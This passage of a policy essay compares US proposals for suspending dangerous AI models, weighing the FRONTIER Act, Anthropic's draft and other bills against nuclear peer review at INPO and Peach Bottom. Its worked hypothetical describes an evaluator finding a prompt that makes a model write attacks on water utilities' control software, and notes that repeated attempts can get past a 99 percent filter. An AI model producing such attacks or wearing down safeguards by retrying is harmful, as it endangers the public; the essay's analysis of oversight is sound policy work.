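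| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | No | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, without notice if urgent | Sales, development and internal use, for 45 days and then 90 | Licensed evaluators refer risks within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | No | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, when Commerce asks | Release or use of the model | Registered evaluators report risks within 72 hours |
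| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | No, but the government can block a release | The government judges a model unsafe | The government, subject to court challenge | The release | Still in dispute |
| House SAFE AI outline | Frontier developers | No | "Serious and immediate danger" | A federal emergency authority | Use of the model, and civil penalties | An outside check |

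None of the seven gives a formal role to peer review in INPO's sense, with a team drawn from other companies in the industry.

### One disputed fault under two of the plans

Suppose a very large developer earns $20 million a day from a model that it runs on its own servers. Its evaluator finds a way to prompt the model to write working attacks on water utilities' control software. The evaluator thinks a single attack could do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer says that other models can do the same and that its new filter stops the technique.

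Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that the risk is imminent and catastrophic. An evaluator that wants to keep its client could delay that decision by running more tests, but it would risk its own license.

The Secretary receives the referral on day 3. Unless the danger is too urgent, the company gets notice and a chance to fix the fault. Suppose the Secretary allows four days and the company installs its filter, which blocks 99 percent of attempts. The evaluator isn't satisfied, because an attacker who tries 100 times still has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

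The company's argument about other models helps it only partly under this bill. The bill excludes information that the public can find elsewhere, but only from sources other than AI models of this kind. Its wording still leaves some room for the company to argue that a rival's model had made the same assistance publicly available.

If the Secretary sides with the evaluator, a provisional order stops the model on day 7. The company can go to court or ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The provisional order expires on day 52. If the fault remains, the Secretary needs a written finding to replace it with a final order. The final order expires on day 142 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If the company meets the order's conditions sooner, the Secretary has to lift it.

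If the Secretary sides with the company, the model stays on sale, and the evaluator has no power to stop it. States could still have some influence, because their attorneys general can choose to receive the evaluators' reports and can sue developers that break certain rules. If the company's published safety framework promised to withdraw a model with this ability, an attorney general could ask a court to enforce that promise.

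Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator also reports within 72 hours, but the company can keep selling while Commerce decides whether to go to court and while a judge considers the evidence. Under ordinary federal procedure, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, or within hours in an emergency. If Commerce files on day 7 and the judge grants the order on day 10, the public is exposed for only three days longer than under the FRONTIER Act.

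A refusal would matter more than the delay, because the model would stay in use and no other federal agency could suspend it. The judge might refuse after finding the company's experts as convincing as the evaluator, or after deciding that the danger isn't near-term. Commerce might appeal, but that could take much longer.

The case for stopping a model before a hearing depends on the size of the possible disaster. In this example, each day of suspension costs $20 million in sales. If there is a 50 percent chance that the evaluator is right, stopping the model is worth the lost sales when a real fault would have at least a 4 percent chance per day of causing $1 billion in damage. For a $100 billion disaster, a 0.04 percent chance per day would be enough. These figures leave out customers' losses, but an immediate order seems easier to justify for disasters far above the bills' $1 billion minimum.

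Both plans would fail if the Commerce Department did not want to act. The Commerce Secretary serves in the president's cabinet and may be pressured to protect a leading American company or to punish one the president dislikes.

Neither plan would do much if the developer had already published the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a risk report no later than the release, but would not have to wait for approval.

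### The arguments over the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has drawn the most detailed criticism, partly because it is the most developed of the bipartisan plans. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. In a paper defending that draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private evaluators would be more agile than a federal regulator, and that sharing enforcement with the states would mean "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". That is a good argument for penalties, but the emergency order would still depend on one federal official.

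The dispute over state laws has been harder to settle. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the June draft. Several organizations, including Public Citizen and the labor federation AFL-CIO, objected to the part that would override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower set of state laws, but it would still stop states from adding their own catastrophic-risk rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. That would affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Jacobs and her co-sponsors would let states go beyond the federal minimum, and Trahan's rewrite would override only the less strict state laws.

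Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. She cited its auditing rules and its narrower effect on state law, but also asked for improvements.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the problem, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who saw managers ignoring their own safety framework might have no incident to report. The government must also review every incident report from a developer, but may choose whether to read one from the public. Peach Bottom is a good reason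 to fix this, because the engineers there were reporting a pattern of neglect that had not yet caused an accident.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticized the bill for establishing the new Commerce office in one line of its definitions. That office would have to write the rules, license the evaluators and read the reports. If it could not hire enough experts, it might license weak evaluators or accept their claims without enough checking.

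### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cited, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice.

This makes an AI safety law more likely, but not necessarily a licensing law. Senate Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

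At the start of December, the proposals stood as follows:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses in September |
| National AI Charter Act | A framework, not yet a bill |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; Trahan was rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | A private draft shared with members of Congress |
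| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text when Reuters described it in September |
| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | Introduced in the Senate |
| House SAFE AI Act | An outline, with bill text to follow |

Any bill that Congress had not passed by early January would expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She would have a Democratic majority in the new House but might lose the bipartisan support that made the bill unusual.

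Democrats also disagreed about who should write an AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

The SAFE AI outline and a revised FRONTIER Act look like the best prospects, because they combine outside checks with an emergency power and do not require every developer to wait for approval. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and Jayapal's charters would need far more political support than either had in December.

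### What would help peer review

A body like INPO would probably not qualify as an official evaluator under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires evaluators to be independent of the industry and AI companies would fund the body and lend it staff. It could still work alongside the licensed evaluators, as INPO works alongside the NRC.

The bill would help such a body most through its rules on safety frameworks. A developer's framework must explain how it incorporates widely accepted industry practices, and a developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. If AI companies agreed on a good standard through the Frontier Model Forum, an auditor could check whether each company followed what it had adopted. A penalty of this size would also give the government an effective intermediate sanction, which the NRC lacked because its fines were small.

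The emergency order would be less useful against a slow decline. In 1985 INPO reported that PECo's managers tolerated low standards at Peach Bottom, but it did not find an immediate danger. A similar report about an AI developer's managers would not justify an emergency order unless it showed that a particular model posed a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has the same limit and would also require a judge to agree.

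Jayapal's charters would address bad management more directly, since a company would have to defend its whole record to renew one. But AI companies might tell a peer team very little if its findings could help end their right to do business. INPO's reports were similarly guarded when the whole industry could read them. A peer body would need clear rules about which findings stayed private and which went to the government.

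The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give reviewers better tests, but it would do little else for peer review until Congress added a sanction for poor results.

Congress could strengthen the FRONTIER Act by making an emergency order last until the developer meets its conditions, with a prompt hearing to protect the company from a mistaken order. PECo had to satisfy the NRC before Peach Bottom could restart, and Unit 2 stayed shut for 783 days. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, the government would have had to renew its final order eight times to keep the reactor shut that long, assuming each renewal lasted 90 days. A developer could wait for the government to stop renewing the order. If the developer had to meet the conditions first, a peer team's advice on how to do so would be worth much more.
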